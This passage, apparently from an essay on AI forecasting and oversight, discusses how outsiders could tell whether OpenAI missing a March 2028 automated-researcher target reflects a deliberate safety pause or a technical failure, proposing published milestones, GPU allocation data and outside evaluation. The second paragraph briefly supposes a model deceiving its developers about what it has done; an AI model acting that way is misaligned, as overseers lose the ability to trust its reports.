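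Extending the deadline is a sensible compromise, but the August figures show that the length is hard to choose. For the week after 7 August, the extension would be about four days if based on the 59% fall in Astra's GPUs, but about four hours if based on the 2% fall in the total.

Some delays will be both a safety decision and a technical failure. If a model deceives its developers about what it has done, OpenAI is right to hold it back, but the model is also bad at research because nobody can rely on its results. Supervision is part of the goal, so if OpenAI misses March 2028 because it can't make its agents honest enough to supervise, that should count mostly as a failed forecast. Delaying a capable and reliable AI researcher to protect against its cyberattack skills would be much closer to a free choice.

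For outsiders to tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to publish most of the evidence before any pause. It would need to specify a test for the automated researcher and the results it expects along the way, such as how often its agents should complete three-day tasks without help at the end of each quarter. The claim that OpenAI chose to delay would be believable if its agents were meeting those expectations when it paused, but not if they were a year behind.

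When it paused, OpenAI would also need to say which work had stopped and why, what would allow the work to resume, and how much delay it expected. It would have to keep publishing GPU allocations by type of model, as it did in September for the summer restrictions. The most convincing evidence would come from an outside evaluator with access to the paused system. If the system passed the research test and failed only the safety requirements, OpenAI would have good grounds for saying it could have met the date.
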